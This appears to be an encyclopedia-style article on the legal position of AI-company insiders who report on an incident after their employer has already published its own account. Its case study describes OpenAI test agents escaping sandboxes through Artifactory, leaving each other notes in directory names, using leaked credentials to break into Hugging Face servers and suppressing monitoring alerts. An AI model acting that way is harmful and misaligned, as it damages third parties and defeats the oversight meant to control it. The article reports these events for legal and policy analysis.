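# Whistleblowing by employees of AI developers after the company has published its own incident report

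## Incident reports and whistleblower reports at AI developers

Companies that train advanced AI models sometimes publish accounts of their own failures, such as a model escaping from a test environment or an intruder entering internal systems. Current and former employees sometimes give their own accounts of the same events to a regulator, a journalist or an outside researcher. When the company has published first, part of the story is already public and the company has committed itself to a version of it. That changes what an employee's account can add and, in some areas of law, what the employee stands to gain or lose by speaking.

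A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. An incident report is a developer's published account of a failure of its own model or security. It is one form of self-disclosure, in which a developer tells the public or an authority about its own failure. In whistleblowing, an insider tells someone who can act, inside or outside the company, about wrongdoing or danger. Insiders include current employees, former staff and contractors, if they have non-public knowledge of the developer. A later report is an insider's report about an incident for which the developer has already published an incident report.

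### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. They worked inside sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to have no open route to the internet, and OpenAI had left off the safeguards of its released products to measure the models' full capability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents got out on 8 July through Artifactory, an internally hosted service for fetching software packages. They also used the names of Artifactory's directories as a message board to leave each other notes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026)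 counts about 1,200 agents that eventually used it. On 10 July one agent posted 14 working user credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where the agents were trying to find solutions to their exercises. Over the next three days agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a computing cluster.

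In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that autonomous agents had broken into its systems and that it did not know which model had powered them. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, its investigators connected that activity to the intrusion the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It added corrections and details to that post on 28 and 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI published its full 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, released a separate 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

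### How the two kinds of report differ

| | Incident report | Whistleblower's report |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The company as an institution | One insider or a small group |
| Audience | The public, including customers, competitors and authorities | Someone able to act, often in confidence |
| Motive | To inform others and to protect the company's standing | Conscience, grievance, fear of harm or hope of an award |
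| Access to facts | All surviving records, with control over what to release | Part of the events, sometimes a part that investigators missed |
| Legal status | A corporate statement that others can use as evidence | Protected or unprotected, depending on its content and recipient |

The row on access needs the most qualification. A developer holds the logs, and no single employee could have reconstructed what hundreds of agents did across several companies' systems. But knowledge is uneven inside a large company, and for some weeks a few OpenAI employees knew things that the people in charge of the response did not. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to the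 technical report, staff traced suspicious network traffic to an earlier version of the board, and the on-call responders advised that the test run did not have to stop. The leaders who handled an outage of Artifactory on 5 July still did not realize that the board existed or understand what it meant.

A developer also decides what its report covers. OpenAI limited its technical report to technical lessons and left its process for responding to alignment incidents, cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, to a separate, ongoing review. An insider might be able to explain more than can be learned from the logs about who knew of the early signals, whom they told and why the tests continued.

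Accounts of how OpenAI discovered the incident appear to differ. OpenAI's post of 21 July credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference helps to reconcile the two. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked, heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and so found out that its own agents were the attackers. On this reading, OpenAI noticed the activity itself but learned what it was from Hugging Face, and the post and the complaint each give only one of these facts.

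Motive is a poor guide to the accuracy of either kind of report. OpenAI said its purpose was to share lessons with the industry, and it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The attorney general calls OpenAI's statements about the attack "self-serving" and the attack "entirely foreseeable". Yet the two sides agree on much of the sequence of events, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. They disagree mainly about blame, where an author's interests do matter. For insiders, the test under most American whistleblower statutes is whether they reasonably believed what they reported, regardless of motive, so an employee with a grudge can qualify.

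Publishing an incident report does not give a developer legal immunity. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers fraudulent business practices, and alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing comes from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office directly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

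### Whom an insider can tell

An insider can go to a manager, the board of directors, a regulator, a legislator, an external evaluator or the press, and each can do different things with the information. A manager can stop a test the same afternoon, without confidential information leaving the company. The board can overrule executives but depends on them for most of its information. Some employees have tried both routes and then turned elsewhere. People familiar with years of internal complaints about security at OpenAI later described them to reporters, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

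Regulators can demand documents and sue, but they may still want information from insiders after a company has published at length. When California sued OpenAI, the attorney general's office said the scope of the problem remained unclear because the company had not answered its detailed questions, and it invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so. Legislators can hold hearings and change the law, but they have little power to fix a problem at a particular company.

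An external evaluator is an outside organization, such as METR, that a developer allows to examine its models or conduct. Evaluators can understand technical warnings that most officials would not, but they are weaker recipients of reports because they usually work on terms agreed with the developer. Apollo Research, one of four evaluators that OpenAI engaged in November 2026, may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently, though Apollo may disclose a refusal to attest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces these terms. Talking to evaluators may also carry a risk for the employee, although the facts are in dispute. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed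 in October 2026 said the company gave his communication with METR as the reason. OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information and that the violations went beyond work with an evaluator.

Going to the press reaches the most people but gives an employee the least legal protection. Under American law on corporate fraud, protection depends heavily on who receives the report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which applies mainly to companies with publicly traded shares, forbids retaliation against employees who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, to a member or committee of Congress, or to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists, so in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) a federal appeals court refused protection to two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers stronger remedies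 but covers fewer people. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the act did not protect a manager who had complained only to his superiors, because he had not gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Neither outcome depended on whether the employees' allegations were true.

### Three legal consequences

"Whistleblower protection" covers three separate legal consequences, and an insider can have one without the others, though public discussion tends to treat them as a single protection.

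Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm that an employer does to an employee because of a report. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. An employee who wins a retaliation case may get the job back along with lost pay, but proving the cause is hard because employers generally offer another reason. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who argue for stronger laws in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and alleged misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and her co-authors conclude that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and nobody has shown that this dismissal was retaliation.

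A company's earlier incident report can matter a great deal to whether a whistleblower is eligible for an award or can bring a private suit on the government's behalf, because both exist to bring the government information it lacks. The report can matter much less to a claim that the company fired someone unlawfully. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The False Claims Act allows a private person to sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of what the suit recovers. Neither route requires the person to have suffered harm at work.

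Freedom from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement protects employees from being sued by the company. Most employees of technology companies sign such agreements, and an employer that may not fire someone for a report might still sue over the documents disclosed with it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives partial protection. It makes people immune from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to a newspaper or an external evaluator.

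Companies can also use contracts to pressure people without firing or suing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and Sayidali and colleagues judge that the law would have given him little help. Unlike a confidentiality clause, a non-disparagement clause can forbid criticism that uses only public facts, which matters after a company has published an incident report.

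An engineer at a publicly traded developer might reasonably believe that the company's incident report deceived shareholders about when managers learned of an escape. If she tells her supervisor, she does not breach confidentiality and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids the company to punish her, but she earns no award. If she reports confidentially to the SEC, she may avoid a breach, be protected from punishment, and earn an award. If she gives the same documents to a reporter, she may get none of these benefits.

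Her position would be even weaker if the escape endangered the public but broke no law, because many whistleblower statutes cover only reports of illegal conduct. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Lawmakers have responded in part. California's 2025 AI safety law includes whistleblower provisions, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for them. A federal bill would cover reports that an AI company failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, even if the danger involves no breach of law, but it was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry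 Insiders* (2026).

### The questions in dispute

A developer can argue that a published incident report should limit what insiders say afterwards. It can say that once the public has the main facts, a further account adds mostly confidential detail, some of which, such as an unfixed vulnerability, would help attackers. An insider can answer that the company chose what to include in the report and may have left out its own managers' decisions.

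The protections for insiders who speak out depend on who receives the report, which law the conduct may have broken and which contracts the insider has signed. Employees often have to work out which protections apply before they know how the company will react.

The California suit bears on whether self-disclosure can replace independent reporting. In response to the suit, OpenAI's spokesperson cited the company's publication of detailed technical and independent reports as part of an "extensive and transparent effort". The attorney general alleges that the true extent of the violations remains unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". The outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research does not resolve this dispute, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, while OpenAI's own chronology of the agents' behavior begins on 8 May.

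## When a later report concerns the same facts

An employee's later report can cover the same incident as the company's report but state different facts. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face intrusion is long and detailed, yet an employee could still describe those weeks without repeating anything in it. The obvious objection to a later report, that the public already knows what it says, may therefore be true of only some of its claims, so testing the objection requires comparing the two accounts claim by claim.

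### The elements of an incident account

A full account of an incident describes the event, its scale, its cause, any earlier warnings, the date of discovery and the company's response. It also characterizes the incident as a whole, for example as an accident, a near miss or the result of negligence.

A later report concerns the same facts as the company's incident report only if every claim in it repeats the incident report. A claim repeats it if a reader of the incident report already knew the claim, or could have worked it out, in the same detail from the company's own statements. Any other claim may add something the company did not mention, contradict the company, or give an opinion about facts that both sides accept.

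If an insider revealed how OpenAI's process for responding to alignment incidents worked, the disclosure would fill a gap that the company openly left in its August report. It would not by itself show that anything in the report was false, though readers could easily mistake the addition for a contradiction.

The definition does not specify how much a reader must be able to infer, or what counts as the company's own statement in the same detail. American courts have faced both questions in cases unrelated to AI.

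### Two legal tests of sameness

The public disclosure bar of the False Claims Act blocks some private suits that rest on public information. In *Springfield Terminal v. Quinn* (1994), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit had to decide when an allegation of fraud is already public. A railway company accused Francis Quinn, an arbitrator the government paid by the day, of billing for days he had not worked. His pay vouchers and telephone records had already become public in an earlier lawsuit.

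The court used the formula X + Y = Z, where X is the false picture someone presented, Y is the true state of affairs, and Z is the allegation of fraud. If X and Y are both public, Z counts as public even if nobody has yet made the accusation, because anyone can put the two together. One of them alone is not enough. Quinn's vouchers supplied X, his claim to have worked on certain days. The telephone records alone did not supply Y, because the railway also had to use its own knowledge of the arbitration and interview people it had traced through the records to show that the work had not taken place. The court therefore let the suit proceed.

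The formula is easy to apply to an AI developer. Suppose a developer has told customers that it monitors every test of its strongest models, and its incident report later reveals that some tests ran without monitoring. Both the claim and the fact that contradicts it are public, so an employee who accuses the company of misleading its customers adds only the accusation. If the company had never disclosed the unmonitored tests, an employee who revealed them would be supplying the missing fact.

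In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), the same court considered when an agency has already acknowledged information so clearly that it can no longer keep it secret. A historian had requested government records about the 1956 disappearance of Jesús de Galíndez, an opponent of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo. The court set three conditions, all of which an earlier release must meet.

The earlier release must be as specific as the information now at issue, so a general admission does not count as disclosure of the details. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the 23 pages that Hugging Face had published on the intrusion by late July with OpenAI's seven bullet points. An OpenAI employee who described the agents' individual steps that week would have gone well beyond what OpenAI had acknowledged, even though the incident was already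 famous.

The information must also be the same, not just similar. In August, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used exposed Hugging Face user credentials in an unrelated research task on 26 May, and said it had no evidence connecting that activity to the July intrusion. An employee's mention of the May episode would match that disclosure, but a claim that it led to the July intrusion would not.

Finally, the release must be official, meaning that the agency itself made it in a documented form. By analogy, Hugging Face's report could not count as an acknowledgment by OpenAI, however detailed it was, and neither could a document leaked by an OpenAI employee.

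The *Springfield Terminal* test depends on what the public could work out, and the *Fitzgibbon* test depends on what the institution has itself confirmed, so an insider can lose under both. If newspapers have printed both halves of an allegation but the company has never confirmed it, her information may be too public to count as new under the first test and may still count as secret under the second. Neither test directly governs what an AI company may demand of its staff, because *Fitzgibbon* concerns government agencies and *Springfield Terminal* concerns suits over fraud against the government.

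### OpenAI's August documents and two later accounts

The technical report and shorter summary that OpenAI released on 26 August already said much about early signals. Besides the observations of late May and 27 June, OpenAI reported that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and that responders found evidence of this on 5 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to these signs the day the report came out, so by the end of August it was already public that OpenAI had missed some.

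OpenAI accepted more blame in its summary than in its technical report. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI also admitted in the summary that a safeguard had been missing. Before the incident, it was already monitoring the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works, in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents. It did not run those monitors on the tests that led to the intrusion.

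OpenAI did not mention in either document that employees had warned executives. The New York Times reported the warnings on 29 September in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. According to the newspaper, two employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion to say that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on time, and the employees said that no additional security protocols followed. Employees also said that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months and that the company had dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly.

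Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company took any security reports or concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, and acknowledged "a need to move faster" in changing its security practices. He neither confirmed nor denied the emails in his published reply.

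David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in *The Atlantic* in early October. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, most recently as its safety transparency lead. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he helped draft the company's preparedness framework, its policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he contrasts this with the redundancy of nuclear engineering and aviation, where designers assume that machines and people will fail and try to ensure that no single failure causes a disaster.

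Robinson's main examples are two incidents that OpenAI had itself reported. One is the Hugging Face intrusion. In the other, a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically as it should have. An OpenAI spokesperson said in response to the essay that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

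The table compares the three accounts of the Hugging Face incident.

| Element | OpenAI, August | The New York Times, 29 September | Robinson, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Repeated | Repeated |
| Scale | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained limited access at two other services | Added, from outside researchers: agents also tried to message Anthropic's Claude | No new claim |
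| Cause | Tasks that no model had solved, very persistent models, messages between agents, no chain-of-thought monitors on these tests | Repeated on weak monitoring; added on pressure to release on time | Opinion: a culture of speed |
| Earlier warnings | Signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | Added: employees' emails to executives months earlier | No new claim |
| Date of discovery | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | No new claim | No new claim |
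| Response | Staff let a test run continue on 27 June and began stopping the tests on 19 July | Added: no additional security protocols after the emails | Opinion: the company reacts to problems after they emerge |
| Characterization | A "rare and unexpected confluence of events" | Contradicted: part of a pattern of not prioritizing security | Opinion, opposed to OpenAI's: trial and error all but guarantees failures |

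The newspaper's account does not contradict any date or event in OpenAI's documents. Its most important addition is about earlier warnings, and the *Springfield Terminal* formula helps to show why. OpenAI had already disclosed that its monitors did not run on the tests. The newspaper added that executives had heard complaints about monitoring and had put the schedule first. Together, the two facts suggest that OpenAI's leaders knew the tests were poorly monitored and continued them, which neither fact suggests alone. The court wrote its formula for fraud, but the reasoning also applies here without an allegation of fraud.

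OpenAI's analysis makes the addition more serious. The company estimates that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI revised and greatly expanded that system after the incident, so the estimate does not show that the monitoring available when the employees wrote their emails would have caught the agents in time.

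The emails also may not concern the same tests. The New York Times did not identify the models or tests the employees meant. The executives' reply was about releasing models on time, but the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. That model came out of training runs that began in May and June, so emails sent months before July may well predate it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part in the intrusion, and the emails could concern that model or an earlier one. The emails are good evidence of how executives treated warnings, but weaker evidence that someone had predicted this failure.

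The emails also do not disprove OpenAI's statement that the leaders responsible for the security incident it opened on 5 July did not know at the time about the agents' message board. The employees complained about monitoring in general, and the newspaper does not report that they knew of the board. It also does not name the executives who answered them, though it reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions.

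The two employees are anonymous because they were not authorized to speak publicly, so readers cannot judge their position or motives. The newspaper's reporters viewed messages, so the evidence that the warnings were given includes more than the employees' memory. But readers have not seen those messages and cannot tell when the employees sent them or what else the exchange contained. The newspaper cites only the employees for the claim that no additional protocols followed. The word "ignored" in the headline is also stronger than the reported facts support, since executives did reply, though they apparently changed nothing. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, as the article discloses, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. OpenAI's admission about the missing monitors provides some confirmation, since it fits what the employees say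 they complained about.

Other parts of the article concern different facts, and several sources there gave their names. Researchers at the security company Hacktron said they had told OpenAI in July about a way to break into its systems, and one of them, Mohan Pedhapati, felt that the company was angry with them. Stuckey later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle, of the Objective-See Foundation, said his team's report of a flaw exposing users' chat logs went unaddressed in OpenAI's official reporting program until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. Pusateri said OpenAI took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised, which is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account. These episodes support the newspaper's claim of a pattern, but they add nothing to what is known about the July intrusion, and OpenAI had no particular reason to include them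 in a report on it.

Robinson's essay argues mostly from public facts. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) raised the question of whether he is a reliable narrator. His reliability matters little for the two incidents, because readers can rely on OpenAI's own account of them and judge his argument for themselves. It matters more for his description of the company as sprinting "from one launch to the next", which draws on his own experience of 12 launches. Outsiders cannot easily check how much care went into each launch, even though they can count them.

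### Hard cases

An employee who tells a journalist only what OpenAI published in August reports the same facts under either test. But employees rarely repeat only what was published. If she confirms that responders let the test run continue on 27 June and says she was one of them, she also reveals that a witness is willing to talk, which is a new fact. An investigator could ask her why they let it continue.

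A claim about when a company discovered a problem should name who knew, what they knew and when, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the claim is new. For example, "OpenAI discovered the problem in May" could either repeat or contradict the August report. In that report the investigation begins on 19 July, but OpenAI also says that some staff noticed parts of the problem as early as late May, and the first event in its table of key events, an agent writing a file to Artifactory, dates from 20 April. An insider who means only that somebody saw something in May is repeating the report. If she means that the leaders responsible for incident response understood the board in May, she contradicts OpenAI's account of what they knew in July.

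An employee may later report that an incident was larger than the company disclosed. OpenAI gave the number of Hugging Face servers on which agents ran code as 41 in its technical report and as "dozens" in its summary. If an engineer said the true number was 60, she would contradict the technical report but only add detail to the summary. Insiders can more easily show that a precise statement is wrong, which gives a cautious company a reason to prefer round words. A later report can also add other incidents. The New York Times counted about a dozen cases in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach organizations, or misbehaved in other ways without instruction. Those cases add to the overall pattern but don't change the size of the July intrusion.

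An employee may accept the facts the company published but characterize them differently in law, calling "negligent" what the company calls unexpected. If she relies only on those facts, she has added a conclusion that any reader could have drawn, and under *Springfield Terminal* the allegation was already public. OpenAI's own move from "could have" to "should have" is a change of this kind. But whether conduct was negligent or reckless often depends on what someone knew beforehand. If an employee calls the tests reckless because she saw executives reject a warning, her report is new only if it describes that rejection; otherwise, a regulator will read "reckless" as another opinion.

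**Confirmation of what outsiders had inferred.** When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the agents. Suppose a newspaper had then printed a researcher's theory that the model was OpenAI's, along with the traces that pointed to it. Suppose also that an OpenAI employee who had seen the internal logs then told Hugging Face that the theory was right. Hugging Face, which was still looking for its attacker, would have had a witness as well as a plausible theory. Under *Springfield Terminal*, the employee might have added nothing, because the press had already published the elements of the allegation. Under *Fitzgibbon*, the fact would have stayed unacknowledged, because neither the newspaper nor the employee could speak for OpenAI. By the definition used here, the employee's confirmation is an addition, because no reader of OpenAI's own statements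 could have known it.

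## How whistleblower law treats information that is already public

An employee whose later report only repeats what her company has published may still be legally protected from dismissal, but even an employee who adds important facts may not receive an award. Both outcomes depend partly on whether the applicable law has a newness requirement, a rule that protects or rewards a report only if it reveals something not already known or public. Lawmakers and judges have argued over such rules for more than 80 years, mostly in disputes about rigged bids, pensions and unpaid wages. They have tended to be stricter about awards than about protection from dismissal.

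A newness requirement also has to specify whose knowledge counts. If an employee tells a regulator what her company posted online the day before, the information may be new to the regulator even though it is already public. Courts have at different times considered what the public knew, what the recipient knew and what the government had in its files.

### American federal employees, 2000 to 2012

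The US civil service provides the clearest example of a newness requirement in employment law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 barred federal agencies from punishing an employee for "any disclosure" that the employee reasonably believed showed a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, among other wrongs. Congress did not define "disclosure", but the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which had exclusive jurisdiction over many cases under the act, gradually did.

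The rule on information that is already public began with *Meuwissen v. Department of Interior* (Lourie, 2000). Larry Meuwissen was a temporary administrative judge who decided who could inherit compensation for land on the White Earth Reservation in Minnesota. His predecessor had ruled that children born outside marriage were not heirs. Meuwissen told his supervisors he thought this was wrong, and they encouraged him to find a way to change it. One left a message calling his draft decision "right on the mark." A departmental appeals board then reversed his decision, and the department ended his appointment, citing the decision he had written as one of its reasons.

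The court held that Meuwissen had disclosed nothing, because published rulings had already made the department's practice public. Judge Lourie wrote that the act was meant for employees who know of wrongdoing that is "concealed or not publicly known". He based this reading on a 1978 Senate report about how easily officials could hide misdeeds in a large bureaucracy, and on a dictionary that defined "disclose" as to expose or make known. Meuwissen argued that even if the practice was public, its illegality was not. The court answered that he had not identified any law the department had broken, which seemed to mean that an employee who did identify one might be protected.

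The court also ruled against Meuwissen on the ground that a mistaken decision by an administrative judge is not itself a violation of law, and that the remedy is an appeal. He would have lost on that ground even if the practice had been secret, so the court did not need a general rule about public information to decide the case. Later judges nevertheless applied the rule.

In the next case, an employee, Kenneth Huffman, had reported alleged wrongdoing to the supervisor he accused of it. At an earlier stage, one member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that decides such claims, wrote that precedent required the board to deny protection to such reports, but disagreed with the precedent. In *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* (2001), the Federal Circuit held that to disclose means "to reveal something that was hidden and not known". Telling a wrongdoer about his own conduct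 reveals nothing, since he already knows about it. The court thus extended the newness requirement from what the public knew to what the recipient knew. Five days later, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, the government's own agency for protecting federal whistleblowers, objected publicly in *Special Counsel Expresses Concern Over Court's Narrow Interpretation of the Whistleblower Protection* (2001).

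*Francisco v. Office of Personnel Management* (Dyk, 2002) concerned Bienvenido Francisco, who had worked for the US Navy in the Philippines from 1968 to 1992. The Office of Personnel Management had refused him a pension because his appointments were temporary or indefinite. He complained that the refusal violated a civil service statute and an executive order, and later alleged that the office had declined to reopen his case in reprisal. Judge Dyk found no protected disclosure because any errors were "apparent on the face of the earlier decision" and Francisco was making legal arguments about facts that everyone could see. The judgment is narrower than some of its language, since Francisco was trying to reopen a case he had already lost. But after it, an employee who made a new legal argument about public facts could no longer expect protection.

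The rule was also applied to a disclosure about physical safety. According to an order of the Merit Systems Protection Board, an administrative judge used *Meuwissen* to deny protection to a July 2006 letter about safety at a hospital. The judge accepted that the concerns were specific enough, but at that stage of the case the letter was unprotected because the issues were already public. The board itself considered the prospect of injury to staff serious.

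The *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (U.S. Congress, 2012) ended the requirement that a disclosure reveal new information. Under 5 U.S.C. § 2302(f)(1), a disclosure does not lose protection merely because it "revealed information that had been previously disclosed". The same applies if the employee made it orally, off duty or to a participant in the wrongdoing, had a particular motive, or waited a long time. The Act defines a disclosure as "a formal or informal communication or transmission", without requiring it to reveal anything. The definition excludes communications about lawful policy choices unless the employee reasonably believes they are evidence of one of the wrongs listed in the statute.

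The bill's history suggests that "previously disclosed" covers more than facts another employee had already reported, though the phrase could be read that narrowly. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2012), in its report *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*, listed *Meuwissen* among the decisions the bill would overturn, and the facts in *Meuwissen* were public because of published rulings.

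The Senate committee thought the court should have asked whether the agency acted "because of" the disclosure, which is a question of fact about the employer. The committee also quoted its 1988 view that protection should not depend on being the first to raise an issue. It took seriously the worry that employees would present ordinary workplace disputes as whistleblowing, but preferred other safeguards. Employees still had to make credible initial allegations to get a hearing, and show that a disinterested observer with the same facts could have reached the same conclusion about wrongdoing.

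Meuwissen might have lost under the 2012 act too, because he disagreed with a ruling rather than reporting a violation. But the court could not have rejected his claim on the ground that his information was public. The act protects federal employees, not the staff of private AI developers. It matters to them mainly as a precedent, because Congress removed the newness requirement after seeing how judges had applied it for more than a decade.

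### California after *Kolla's*

California's general whistleblower statute covers private employees, including those who work in the state for AI developers. Section 1102.5(b) of the Labor Code forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for "disclosing information" to a government agency, to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of law.

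California courts at first adopted the federal rule. In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), a state appeals court relied on *Huffman* and a dictionary to hold that a report of information already known was not a protected disclosure. Congress rejected the federal decisions that November. In *Hager v. County of Los Angeles* (2014), another panel accepted the dictionary meaning but held that protection was not limited to the first employee to report a violation. It reasoned that such a limit would keep employees quiet for fear that someone else had already reported.

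The state supreme court resolved the conflict in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (Liu, 2023). In April 2014, a bartender at an Orange County nightclub told the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. A lower court held that she had disclosed nothing because the owner already knew he had not paid her. It defined disclosure as revealing something that was new to the recipient, or that the speaker believed was new to them.

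The supreme court unanimously disagreed. Justice Liu pointed out that other California statutes use "disclose" for facts the recipient may already know. Landlords must disclose dangerous mold even if the tenants noticed it first, and home sellers must disclose whether the house has a patio or a gazebo. In such disclosures, the speaker "tends to have special access" to the information. He also noted that section 1102.5(b) covers reports to people who can discover, investigate or correct a violation, and someone who already knows about a violation can still correct it.

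Liu then reasoned that the lower court's rule would not have protected an employee for confirming a violation that she knew a colleague had already reported, even though that court had denied that it was protecting only the first person to report. Investigators would lose corroboration, and employers could more easily ignore a lone complaint. Liu added that employees may be more willing to speak when they know that others are doing so.

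The court in *Kolla's* held that a report can be a protected disclosure "even if the recipient already knows of the violation". The violation in that case was not public knowledge, since few people outside the nightclub could have known about three unpaid shifts. Strictly speaking, the judgment therefore leaves open whether the law protects an engineer who tells the state's attorney general what her employer has already posted on its website.

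The reasoning nevertheless makes it hard to exclude her. If the attorney general's office has read the post, it already knows the facts, and *Kolla's* covers her report directly. If it has not, the facts are new to the office, and her report would have counted even under the lower court's narrower definition. To deny her protection, a judge would have to add a separate exclusion for public facts, as the Federal Circuit did in *Meuwissen*. Liu notes that Congress overruled that decision, and he calls the parallel federal protections instructive but not binding.

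Section 1102.5(b) most likely covers public facts, although the court did not formally decide the question in *Kolla's*. Liu describes workplace wrongdoing as a type of information to which employees tend to have special access, whether or not a particular recipient already knows the details. Publishing some of the facts does not change what type of information it is. An employer could still argue otherwise, because the court disapproved *Mize-Kurzman* only "to the extent it is inconsistent" with the new ruling, and anyone can read a company's website.

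The statute also does not cover an employee who tells only a newspaper, or one who reports a danger that she does not reasonably believe to be unlawful. It does not cover disagreements over policy or discretionary decisions either. An employer can defeat a claim if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

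In Britain, section 43L(3) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 expressly covers information the recipient already knows. Where the recipient "is already aware of it", disclosing the information means bringing it to their attention. A worker can therefore make a protected disclosure to a manager or regulator who already knows everything in it. The act contains no exclusion for public facts, so the reasoning that applies to the California engineer applies here too, and the statute's text supports it more firmly.

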